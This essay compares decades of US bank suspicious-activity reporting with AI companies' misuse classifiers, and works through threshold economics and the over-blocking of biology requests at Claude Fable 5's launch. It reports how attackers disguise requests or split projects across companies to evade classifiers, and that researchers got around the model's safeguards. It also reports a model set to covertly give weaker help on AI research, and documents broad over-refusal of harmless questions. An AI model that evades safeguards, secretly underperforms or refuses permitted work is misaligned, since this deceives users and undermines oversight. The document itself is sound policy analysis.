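# What decades of bank suspicious-activity monitoring show about calibrating AI misuse classifiers

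## How banks report suspicion and how AI companies screen for misuse

In suspicious-activity monitoring, banks scan their customers' transactions for signs of crime and report what they find to the government. American banks have done this under a uniform federal rule since 1996. Companies that sell access to AI models have more recently built similar systems, called misuse classifiers, which automatically judge whether a request to a model, or the model's answer, falls in a prohibited or restricted field such as biological weapons or hacking. Nearly everyone either system monitors is innocent, and the few who aren't try to look like the rest. Someone therefore has to decide how suspicious a case must look before the system reacts. Banks have been making that decision for thirty years, which raises the question of what AI companies can learn from them.

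### From a cash deposit to a federal database

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep certain records and report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set up the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) in 1990, and Congress authorized the reporting of suspicious transactions in 1992, according to FinCEN's timeline. FinCEN now receives banks' reports and writes the rules for them. Its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) took effect on April 1, 1996. It replaced the older criminal referral forms with a single document, the suspicious activity report (SAR), which a bank must send in confidence when it suspects that a customer's activity is linked to crime. All SARs from banks go to one address and into one database.

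After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act made anti-money-laundering programs compulsory for financial institutions, and over the next five years FinCEN extended the duty to file SARs to securities brokers, casinos, mutual funds and some insurers. Institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) reports a lower, calendar-year total of 4.1 million and attributes 2.19 million of it to banks, savings associations and credit unions.

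The law does not fully explain the growth. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look* extended the pre-2001 trend in bank filings and projected about 600,000 for 2014. Banks filed 927,000, although the PATRIOT Act had not widened the range of activity they had to report. The first few years of a new reporting system are a weak basis for forecasting filings thirteen years later, and the Center acknowledges that the number of reportable transactions may have grown. It also lists tougher regulators and banks' tendency to err on the side of reporting as possible causes. Reporting a case mainly to avoid blame for not reporting it is called defensive filing.

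Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $3,000 in cash on ten days out of fifteen. Each deposit is well below $10,000, so the bank doesn't file an automatic cash report. The money may be ordinary takings, or the owner may be structuring, which means splitting a large sum into deposits small enough to stay under the reporting line. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives almost exactly this pattern as an example. It is a chapter of the manual that federal examiners use to inspect banks, and it comes from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators agree on common standards.

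A bank's transaction monitoring software scans transactions for suspicious patterns and raises alerts, which are unconfirmed cases for staff to review. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes how this works in practice, drawing on 63 interviews with people in compliance, technology, regulation and law enforcement. Most systems apply fixed rules about amounts, speed, counterparties and countries. Some also compare customers with their own past activity or with similar customers. Banks usually run transactions through the software in daily, weekly or monthly batches, so the money has already moved by the time a rule triggers an alert.

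Analysts then review the alert, in up to three levels at a large bank. The first level closes alerts that are obviously innocent, the second looks for grounds for concern, and the third investigates at length and recommends whether to file a report. Analysts at the lower levels are often recent graduates in offshore offices, and one former analyst told Redhead that the job was "like drinking from a fire hose." An analyst will probably close an alert if the customer file describes a busy restaurant that takes mostly cash, but will send it up a level if the restaurant closed in the spring. According to estimates Redhead collected, between 2 and 10 percent of alerts across the industry lead to a report.

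The legal test is deliberately loose. A bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, and FFIEC's manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment." The current regulation, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that total at least $5,000 where the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of several things, including that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank, having looked, knows of no reasonable explanation. Before the rule took effect in 1996, some commenters objected that this clause made banks report conduct they could not tie to any wrongdoing. FinCEN kept it, arguing that laundering consists of "apparently lawful steps" taken for an unlawful purpose. A bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Under FFIEC's manual, that period starts when a review finds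 the activity suspicious, not when software raises the alert.

If the bank files a SAR, it is not allowed to tell the restaurant owner. The owner cannot successfully sue over the report, because federal law protects the bank from liability to anyone for making it, even if the report is voluntary and the sum is below $5,000. The SAR does not freeze the money or close the account. The bank decides whether to keep the customer, and the police sometimes ask a bank to leave a suspect account open.

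The report may then start a case, turn up years later when an agent searches the owner's name, or do neither. Some 464 agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool, and users ran more than 63.9 million searches of the data in fiscal 2025. FinCEN, citing the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators, reports that 11.7 percent of the investigations they opened that year began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a SAR, and 88.6 percent had at least one such filing on the main subject. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, surveyed six federal agencies and estimated that 72 percent of staff who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used these reports (GAO 2020). Investigators rely on the database, but these percentages are shares of investigations or investigators, not of filings, so they don't show what share of the 4.8 million SARs pointed to a crime.

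In 2021, Congress asked for law enforcement to give banks more feedback. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed another revision to the framework, which would rework the anti-money-laundering programs of banks and other institutions to try to improve results for them and for law enforcement.

### From a prompt to an answer, a fallback or a block

In another invented example, a graduate student gives a virology paper to Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, and asks for help planning an experiment. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. The paper can therefore trigger a classifier even if the student's own question would not.

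These classifiers are AI systems smaller than the model they guard. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff write a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, to separate restricted content from permitted content. They then use those rules to develop training data for the classifier. The classifier runs during the exchange and can react to both the request and the model's output.

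If no classifier flags the request, the student gets an answer. But virology is one of the fields in which Opus 5.5 restricts dual-use requests, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. When a classifier flags one, the system falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, instead of refusing. The student sees a notice of the switch and can edit the message and try again. Programmers who use the model through Anthropic's developer interface have to set up fallbacks themselves; until they do, a flagged request stops without an answer. The system blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. An organization that does legitimate life-science research can apply for trusted access, which loosens the safeguards for users whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked.

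Anthropic sets some of these classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the safety margin and describes its use in cybersecurity. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the company made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch and said it knew users would find the false alarms frustrating.

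A slower layer of screening covers accounts and patterns of use. Anthropic analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact and factors account "trust signals" into its safeguards. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI has trained its GPT-6 Astra model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A company can also have staff review the account, ban the user, or make a referral, which is a voluntary report to the police.

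Whether a person reviews an alert before it has consequences matters for tuning. On Redhead's figures, bank staff dismiss at least nine in ten alerts before anything reaches the government. A bank can therefore tolerate software that is usually wrong, although its analysts spend time on the false alerts. No analyst reviews a misuse classifier's decision before it takes effect, so a mistake affects the user within seconds.

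### How to score a detector

People in both fields use the same words for different quantities, so "usually wrong" needs a more exact definition. The table below uses an invented example of 100,000 cases, 100 of which are misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

- **Base rate** is the share of all cases that really are misuse: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1 percent.
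- **Recall** is the share of real misuse that the detector flags: 90 out of 100, or 90 percent.
- **False-positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are right: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8 percent.

If one case in 1,000 is misuse, a detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases will still be wrong in about eleven of every twelve alerts. This happens because the base rate of misuse is so low. Innocent cases outnumber misuse 999 to 1, so 1% of the innocent cases is far more than 90% of the misuse cases.

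The threshold is the score or amount above which the detector raises an alert or blocks the activity. If a higher threshold cuts false alarms from 999 to 100 and catches from 90 to 60, precision rises to 37.5 percent, but missed cases rise from 10 to 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each miss and each false alarm does, which the table doesn't show.

Bankers often quote a "false positive rate" of 70 to 95 percent, the range that Redhead reports, by which they mean the share of alerts that are wrong. In the terms used here, that is a precision of 5 to 30 percent, and it doesn't measure how many innocent customers the software correctly did not flag. An alert counts as right if an analyst found the activity unusual or suspicious, which is only a judgment about the activity and not proof of a crime. Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the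 cases that the software missed. The most quoted estimates of money laundering worldwide, which Redhead takes from the United Nations, range from $800 billion to $2 trillion a year.

### Where the two systems differ

| | US banks | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Congress and federal agencies define what banks must report; each bank sets its own alert thresholds, and examiners review them | The company, sometimes under government pressure |
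| Stopped or only reported | Reported, usually after the money has moved | Stopped, or sent to a weaker model, during the exchange; referral to the police is voluntary |
| Information the detector has | Amounts, dates, counterparties and a customer file, at one bank | The full text of the request, files and answer, at one company; often little about who is asking |
| Legal protection for reporting | Federal law protects the bank from liability for filing | The banks' protection covers financial institutions, not AI companies |
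| Secrecy toward the customer | The bank may not reveal that it has filed | Anthropic notifies the user of a fallback |
| Worst harm from a miss | Criminal proceeds or terrorist funds move unnoticed | A user gets real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack |

Banks and AI companies both have to infer purpose from acts that are often lawful in themselves. This is their most important similarity, though the table omits it. Whether opening an account or wiring money is part of a crime depends on the purpose. The same is true of growing a dangerous pathogen, which makers of live vaccines have to do, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. FinCEN observed in 1996 that skilled launderers split transactions among several banks so that no single bank sees them all. Nothing obvious prevents a careful user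 from splitting a project among several AI companies in the same way.

SARs are secret, so the restaurant owner cannot use one to find out where the bank's threshold lies. The student, by contrast, learns of the fallback at once. This is fairer, and it gives the company complaints it can use to correct its errors, but an attacker gets the same information. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

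Banks and AI companies differ less in who writes the rules than it may seem, because government can influence an AI company's threshold even when no statute sets it. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. It lifted them on June 30, after Anthropic worked with officials and trained a classifier that blocks the technique but also raises more false alarms in routine coding.

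Banking experience may apply only partly to AI misuse, because a detector meant to prevent a catastrophe can tolerate fewer misses than one that only has to give police useful leads. FFIEC tells examiners that a bank cannot, as a practical matter, detect and report every illicit transaction, and the reporting system operates despite those misses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic."

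People fall into roughly three groups on how to tune such detectors. Some want fewer, more certain alerts, because weak alerts make the good ones harder to find and waste the time of everyone who has to deal with them. Others accept many false alarms where a single miss could do enormous damage. A third group thinks better detection eases the trade-off, so that a company can flag fewer innocent users without letting more misuse through.

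## The case for fewer, more certain alerts

An alert is only useful if someone acts on it, and investigators have limited time. Once they have more alerts than they can check, weak alerts take time away from stronger ones. As a result, investigators can find less crime even when the detector flags more of it.

### Where the complaint about defensive filing began

FinCEN's director was already making this argument eight years after the SAR was introduced. Fox (2004), in *Remarks of William J. Fox*, told a seminar of bankers and lawyers that "defensive filing" bore directly on the purpose of the reporting system. He used the term for SARs about activity that "really is not suspicious," which banks often filed on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers. Banks had reason to be nervous, because one had just agreed to forfeit $40 million over missing and inaccurate SARs in a deal that put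 off a criminal prosecution. Fox had also heard too many stories of examiners comparing a bank's SAR count with those of similar-sized banks, which encourages banks to file more even without the threat of a fine.

Fox thought weak reports diluted the value of the rest, and that reports on innocent activity had "no business rattling around in a government computer." Fox often heard people ask why the government would object to more information, and conceded in the speech that computer memory was cheap and new tools might help filter the reports. But the privacy objection would hold even if software could sort the reports perfectly.

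A later director, Robert Werner, told reporters that defensive filing was no longer an issue, according to American Banker's *Defying Forecasts, SAR Filings Didn't Spike*, though some observers didn't quite agree. Today's officials think it still is. Hurley (2025), in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*, blamed regulatory pressure for "more and more of the not so useful SARs." In one of his examples, which resembles the restaurant owner's case, banks file large numbers of structuring reports on businesses they know are legitimate, and some then close the customer's account. A month later FinCEN (2025) and the bank regulators issued guidance on structuring reports, repeat reviews of customers already reported, and decisions not to file. The rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would steer banks toward the most "highly useful" information.

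Two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) want to go further and raise the $5,000 SAR threshold, which dates from the 1990s. In a letter to FinCEN, they say that 4 percent of SARs lead to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That figure comes from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and the chairmen apply it to the 4.8 million SARs filed in 2025. The follow-up rate is also a narrow measure of usefulness, because an agent can find and use a SAR in the database without contacting the bank.

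### How extra reports can hide good ones

In a hypothetical example, a bank handles 1,000 transactions, 40 of them criminal. The 100 transactions the bank finds most suspicious include 30 of the 40. The agency that receives the bank's reports has enough staff to check 100 reports.

| What the bank reports, unranked | Crimes among the reports | Precision | Crimes the agency finds in 100 checks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
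| The 100 most suspicious | 30 | 30% | 30 |
| The 200 most suspicious | 34 | 17% | about 17 |
| All 1,000 | 40 | 4% | about 4 |

If the bank reports only the top 100, the agency checks them all and finds 30 crimes. If the bank reports everything without indicating which transactions look worst, the agency has to pick 100 at random and will find about 4. The middle row assumes that the next 100 transactions contain 4 more crimes. Reporting those too raises recall from 75 to 85 percent, but the agency finds only about half as many crimes as it does with the top 100 alone.

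When there are more reports than the agency can check, the expected number of crimes found is the number of checks multiplied by precision. The agency would have to check 750 of the 1,000 unranked reports to find 30 crimes again. But a bank can also send too few reports. If it sent only its top 50, the agency would use only half its capacity. This is therefore a case for sending about as many alerts as people can check, which may be more than a bank would like to file.

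This result holds only if the reports carry no reliable ranking and the agency can't check more of them. If the bank sent all 1,000 ranked well, the agency would start at the top, find the same 30 crimes, and have the other 900 reports on file in case they mattered later. If the agency could check all 1,000, it would find all 40 crimes, and selective reporting would only make it miss ten of them.

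American banking fits the assumption about capacity fairly well. Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money*, written after journalists obtained about 2,100 leaked SARs in 2020, estimated that banks filed about 4,000 SARs a year for each FinCEN employee. FinCEN's staff had grown by about 70 percent since 2001, while SARs from banks had quadrupled since 2003.

The assumption about ranking fits less well. A SAR includes names, amounts and a written account, and investigators often search the database for a person they already have in mind. A weak report about someone else barely slows that search. Weak reports are a bigger problem when investigators read through new SARs to find cases to open, but the tax investigators' figures suggest that this use is less common.

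Brookings also cites a comparison by the economists Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden. In the late 2000s, Dutch banks filed fewer reports while American filings rose sharply, yet money laundering convictions increased in the Netherlands and stayed roughly flat in the United States. This fits the argument, but the two countries differ in so many other ways that the comparison supports it only weakly.

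### Why a bank would report everything

The economist Előd Takáts modeled the incentives that could lead a bank to bury its own best reports, which the illustration doesn't explain. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006), he named the problem after the boy in the fable whose false alarms made his real one useless. He sums up the finding in the journal version (Takáts, 2011) as "more reports can mean less information."

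The model has two players, a bank and the government, and a single transaction that may be money laundering. Events run in this order:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it gets a high or low signal, which is right more often than wrong but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to report the transaction, which also costs money. Without a signal it has nothing to report.
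3. The government sees only whether there is a report. It then decides how hard to investigate, and each increase in effort costs more than the last.
4. If the government proves laundering and the bank didn't report it, the bank pays a fine. A report on an innocent customer carries no fine.

The government never learns how suspicious a transaction looked to the bank. A short form can't convey everything a banker knows about a customer, and nobody can reconstruct that knowledge years later to judge whether the bank's decision was reasonable. So a bank that had little reason for suspicion can't count on that as a defense if the transaction turns out to be criminal.

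A bank with a low signal compares the cost of reporting with the expected cost of keeping quiet. It reports when:

chance of laundering × chance the government uncovers it without a report × fine > cost of a report

In the earlier illustration, 10 of the 900 less suspicious transactions were criminal, or about 1.1 percent. Suppose a report costs $50, and the government has a 1 percent chance of uncovering a crime the bank didn't report. If the fine is $100,000, each unreported transaction costs the bank $11 on average, so it reports none of them. If the fine is $1 million, the average rises to $111, and the bank reports all 900. Above $450,000, reporting is cheaper than staying silent, even though the bank is no more suspicious of these customers than before.

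A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, the bank in this illustration saves money by not looking at all until the fine reaches $50,000. The model therefore has three main outcomes:

| Fine | What the bank does | What the government learns from a report | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Doesn't monitor or report | There are no reports | Low |
| In between | Monitors, and reports only high signals | The signal was high | Highest |
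| Too high | Monitors, and reports everything | Nothing | As low as with no reports |

In the model, the government investigates a transaction harder the more likely it is to be laundering. When the bank reports everything, the government can't use the reports to judge that likelihood, so it spreads its effort evenly and prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had done no monitoring. Society is worse off than with no reports, because the bank has paid for monitoring and paperwork that have no benefit.

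It also follows that fines for failing to report should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government investigates more harmful crimes harder, so it is more likely to discover one that the bank failed to report. This raises the bank's expected penalty even if the fine stays the same, and a fine that was about right can then push the bank into reporting everything. Takáts concluded that the tougher penalties of the PATRIOT Act may have been an understandable mistake.

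He proposed smaller fines and a safe harbor that would temporarily exempt banks with good reporting records from fines. His most unusual proposal was to charge banks a fee for every report. Each report makes the others slightly less useful, and a bank that isn't charged for this will file too many.

Suppose software cuts the cost of a report in the illustration from $50 to $2. The bank would then prefer reporting everything to picking out its top 100 if the fine is above $18,000, and it would prefer not monitoring at all to picking out its top 100 if the fine is below $34,000, so no fine would get it to look carefully and report selectively. A fee of $48 per report would restore the original range of workable fines. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole so that the fee didn't act as a tax on banking.

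Takáts's own version assumes that the signal is equally accurate for criminal and innocent transactions, which the illustration does not. Under that assumption a workable fine exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring, c the cost of a report, α the base rate of laundering and δ the chance that the signal is right. A fee helps by raising c. A more accurate detector helps by raising δ.

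This makes some current reform ideas look riskier. Hurley complained that the instructions for completing a SAR run to 170 pages, and the House chairmen want simpler filing requirements and more use of AI. Both changes would save banks time, but if reports become easier to file and nothing else changes, the model predicts more weak reports. The chairmen also want regulators to stop penalizing failures that matter little to law enforcement, which should reduce weak reports, and AI could make the signal more accurate as well as reduce the paperwork.

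Fox stressed that FinCEN penalized significant failures in a bank's whole program, so a bank with sound procedures may have less to fear from one missed transaction than Takáts's model implies. Takáts anticipated this objection, arguing that regulators test those procedures by checking whether the bank caught the transactions that later looked suspicious. He also found American data consistent with the model, since fines and filings rose while prosecutions fell after 1999, although other things could have caused the same pattern.

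### Alerts that people review, and blocks that nobody does

An AI company can run into the same problem when a classifier flags accounts for its staff to review. Staff hours are limited, and many weak flags could hide a serious one. But the company has an advantage over the government in Takáts's model. Its classifier can score every alert, and its reviewers can read the conversation behind each one, so the company can set a low threshold and still review the worst cases first.

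Ranking by score only works if the scores are good. A careful attacker makes a dangerous request look like ordinary research, and may rank near the bottom. The company also loses much of its advantage when it refers a user to the police, because they can't compare that user with the users it didn't report.

The argument for fewer alerts doesn't apply to automatic blocks, because they don't use up anyone's reviewing time. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless biology questions, the next dangerous question is no harder to block. Takáts's advice to reduce penalties as the harm grows doesn't apply either, because in his model a report prevents nothing until the government acts on it, whereas a block withholds help immediately.

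A mistaken block harms the user, so people who want fewer blocks have to argue that users lose too much or that many blocks prevent nothing. Mistaken blocks may also have an indirect crying-wolf effect. Scientists who often have to reword harmless questions to get an answer will start to behave like people trying to evade the classifier, and the company will find it harder to tell them apart.

### What scientists and developers object to

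When The Verge asked Claude Fable 5 basic biology questions in June 2026, the model refused to describe a cell membrane, explain how asthma drugs work or say what causes hay fever, according to IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), a Chinese account of the test. The model was less restrictive on chemistry, briefly describing the explosive TNT without explaining how to make it.

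Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the classifier switched models in a session where the only user input was the word "hello!" *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes this and several similar bug reports, and notes that with tens of millions of users, blocking even a small share of them "makes a racket." These complaints can't establish an error rate, because people whose requests go through have no reason to file one. In biology, though, the blocks were almost certainly broad, since Anthropic says it chose to launch that way.

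The block did limited harm to users asking basic questions, because Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that took over, gave a full answer in nearly every case The Verge tried. For the same reason, the block kept almost nothing from a would-be attacker. Blocks hinder both users and attackers more on tasks where the stronger model would do noticeably better.

Patro (2026), in *Fable is not a useful model*, describes a task where a better model might have helped. Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that estimates from sequencing data how much of each RNA transcript a sample contains, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Older Claude models had already helped with several such rewrites. Patro wrote a detailed plan with instructions for implementation and testing, but Fable 5 immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. Patro called the classifier "stupendously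 miscalibrated." The task was to translate existing software, and it involved biology only because of what the software was for.

*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* makes the broadest case against the blocking. An anonymous biologist wrote it as a guest post for Cremieux while Fable 5 was offline because of the export controls. The biologist first argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to restrict a new technology. Nearly every technology can do harm as well as good, so they should have to show that the new one's balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad, not just that they can imagine a catastrophe.

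The biologist doesn't think Anthropic has met that burden, partly because outsiders can't inspect the tests behind its claims. The company's safety document for Fable 5 gives results on tasks such as evading the screening of DNA orders, but doesn't include the questions or the model's answers. The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, an Anthropic biology benchmark that outsiders can obtain, and reported finding several errors within an hour. One question was about which human organ some data came from, although the genes were from mice. This is only indirect evidence about the unpublished tests, which the biologist admits "could be perfectly fine."

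The biologist also expects AI abilities to grow gradually, which would leave time to respond to problems as they appear, but would worry if a model went overnight from failing high-school chemistry to organizing the production of sarin. The biologist expects Chinese models to catch up within a year, whatever American companies restrict. A model that refuses to help with biology also can't help develop treatments, and the biologist thinks AI could save millions of lives in biology.

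These arguments conflict at one point. The biologist argues that Anthropic overstates what AI can do because slow experiments hold biology back more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, blocking a clever model harms medicine less than the post suggests. The argument about gradual progress is stronger, but it holds only if people notice a dangerous ability before someone uses it and the first serious misuse is small enough to learn from.

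Many of the angriest reactions to Fable 5 were about Anthropic setting the model to give deliberately weaker help with advanced AI research without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calling this "appalling." Anthropic had estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so the number of false alarms can't have been the main objection. Users can't challenge a mistake they don't know about. Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before and was excited about the model, thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

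In August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Users could ask about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

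## The case for accepting many false alarms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 knowing that the launch settings would block many harmless biology questions. People who defend that choice argue that blocking a request can make sense even when it is almost certainly innocent, because a false alarm wastes a little of one user's time, while a miss could help someone kill a great many people.

### How likely misuse has to be

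Suppose a detector estimates the probability p that a case is misuse. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the case does harm only if it is innocent, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_false. Letting it through does harm only if it is misuse, so the expected cost of that is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

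which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The right threshold for flagging a case depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the detector should flag any case with more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9 percent) of being misuse. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001 (about 0.01 percent). Alerts just above that threshold are still worth raising, even though almost 10,000 will be wrong for each one that is right.

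In the earlier example defining precision and recall, 1 case in 1,000 was misuse. If missing a case of misuse is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag a case only if it is at least about 90 times as likely as the average case to be misuse. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the average case is already ten times over the threshold, so the detector should flag everything except cases that look much safer than average.

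This table compares the two detector settings from the same example with flagging nothing and flagging everything. It shows the total harm from errors under each option, counting a false alarm as 1.

| Setting | False alarms | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Higher threshold | 100 | 40 | 500 | 400,100 |
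| Lower threshold | 999 | 10 | 1,099 | 100,999 |
| Flag everything | 99,900 | 0 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the higher threshold is best, and the lower one is slightly worse than having no detector. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, flagging everything is slightly better than using the detector at either setting. The lower threshold catches 30 more cases than the higher one but raises 899 more false alarms, so it is better only if a miss is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. People who agree on every count in the table can therefore disagree about where to set the threshold because they weigh misses differently.

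The rule depends on the detector's probabilities being calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 100 of the cases it rates at 1 percent are misuse. Calibration is hard to check at very low probabilities. A company would have to investigate tens of thousands of cases rated at 0.01 percent to find a few that were misuse. Attackers also write their requests to look safe, so the estimates may be least accurate for the people the company most wants to stop.

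Someone also has to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The harm of a miss is the harm that blocking that one request would have prevented on average. This is far less than the harm of a biological attack, because most malicious users would fail even with an answer. Say an attack would be 10 billion times as bad as one wrongly blocked question. If answering a malicious request has a one in a million chance of causing an attack that wouldn't otherwise happen, a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance is one in a billion, it is only 10 times as bad. Nobody can measure that chance well enough to choose between these estimates, and someone who guesses high enough can justify blocking any request.

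Finally, the rule assumes that each false alarm does the same harm however many there are. This is roughly true of automatic blocks, but not of alerts that people review, because each additional alert leaves reviewers less time for the others.

### Weak reports in a searchable archive

Few of the transactions that banks miss could do as much damage as a biological weapon, so the case for heavy reporting in banking depends more on how the reports can be used later. FinCEN keeps SARs in a searchable database, and one that gives nobody a reason to act today may become useful when its subject turns up in another case.

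Weak reports can also add up. Suppose the odds that a customer is laundering money are 1 to 1,000, and a weak SAR makes those odds ten times higher. After one report they are 1 to 100, which few investigators would pursue. If two more banks file equally weak reports on the same person, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or a 50 percent chance. None of the three banks could have seen this alone, and a strict filing threshold at each bank would have kept all three reports out of the database.

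This works only if the reports are independent evidence. Three banks that run the same rule on cash deposits may all report the same honest restaurant owner, and the second and third reports add almost no new evidence.

The tax investigators' figures give the archive argument some support. Far more of their investigations had a Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject than began with one, so counting only the investigations that began with a report could miss most of the ways reports are used. But the figures probably overstate how much suspicious-activity reports contribute, because they include automatic reports on large cash transactions and filings that may not have helped the investigation.

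The archive is also less useful if the people who need it can't search it. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* cites a 2020 GAO study in which more than 85 percent of federal law enforcement offices had direct access to the database, compared with 54 percent of state offices and 1 percent of local ones. GAO found that FinCEN had no written procedures for identifying which agencies without direct access could use the reports more.

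It is hard to find out how much the reports help. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) found that FinCEN and some law enforcement agencies had measures of the reports' usefulness but didn't share them with the industry regularly or broadly. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most agencies didn't collect data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected the outcome of cases. GAO noted that some banks question whether the system is worth its cost when so little public information exists about its use.

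Without that data, nobody can say when a report is too weak to be worth filing. Suppose a report costs $50, as in the earlier illustration of Takáts's model. If 1 weak report in 200 eventually helps a case, each useful one costs $10,000, which may be a bargain, but at 1 in 20,000 the cost rises to $1 million. Neither figure includes innocent customers' loss of privacy or the harm to those whose banks close their accounts.

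For AI companies, the archive argument supports keeping records of weak signals but not blocking requests, because a block can only help at the time of the request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. Thirty days is short compared with a database that investigators search years later, and the data covers only one company's users. Business customers objected to the policy. In September, Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use the new model with no retention until a system for storing the data on their own cloud infrastructure was ready.

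### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic's earlier models had classifiers that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By June 2026 the company was no longer sure this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and the models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this decision. Most of them used Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with some safeguards removed for approved users. In one exercise, six PhD biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that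 the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

That result suggests the model can make up for missing expertise, and Anthropic fears a weapons program could use it that way. But there were only six pairs, and all of them had the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with people working unaided. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. The model often proposed overcomplicated designs and overestimated how well they would work. Anthropic concluded that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from such weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model."

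The cost-ratio rule gives its lowest thresholds when there is a low probability of enormous harm. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, and later estimated that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), defended the tradeoff. He thought Anthropic should work to reduce the false alarms, but he also thought users were comparing Fable 5 with a more precise version that didn't exist yet. Without the broad safeguards, he argued, they would have had Opus for every request instead of about 5 percent of them. On this view, a false alarm did a biology user little harm, since the user got the same model as before.

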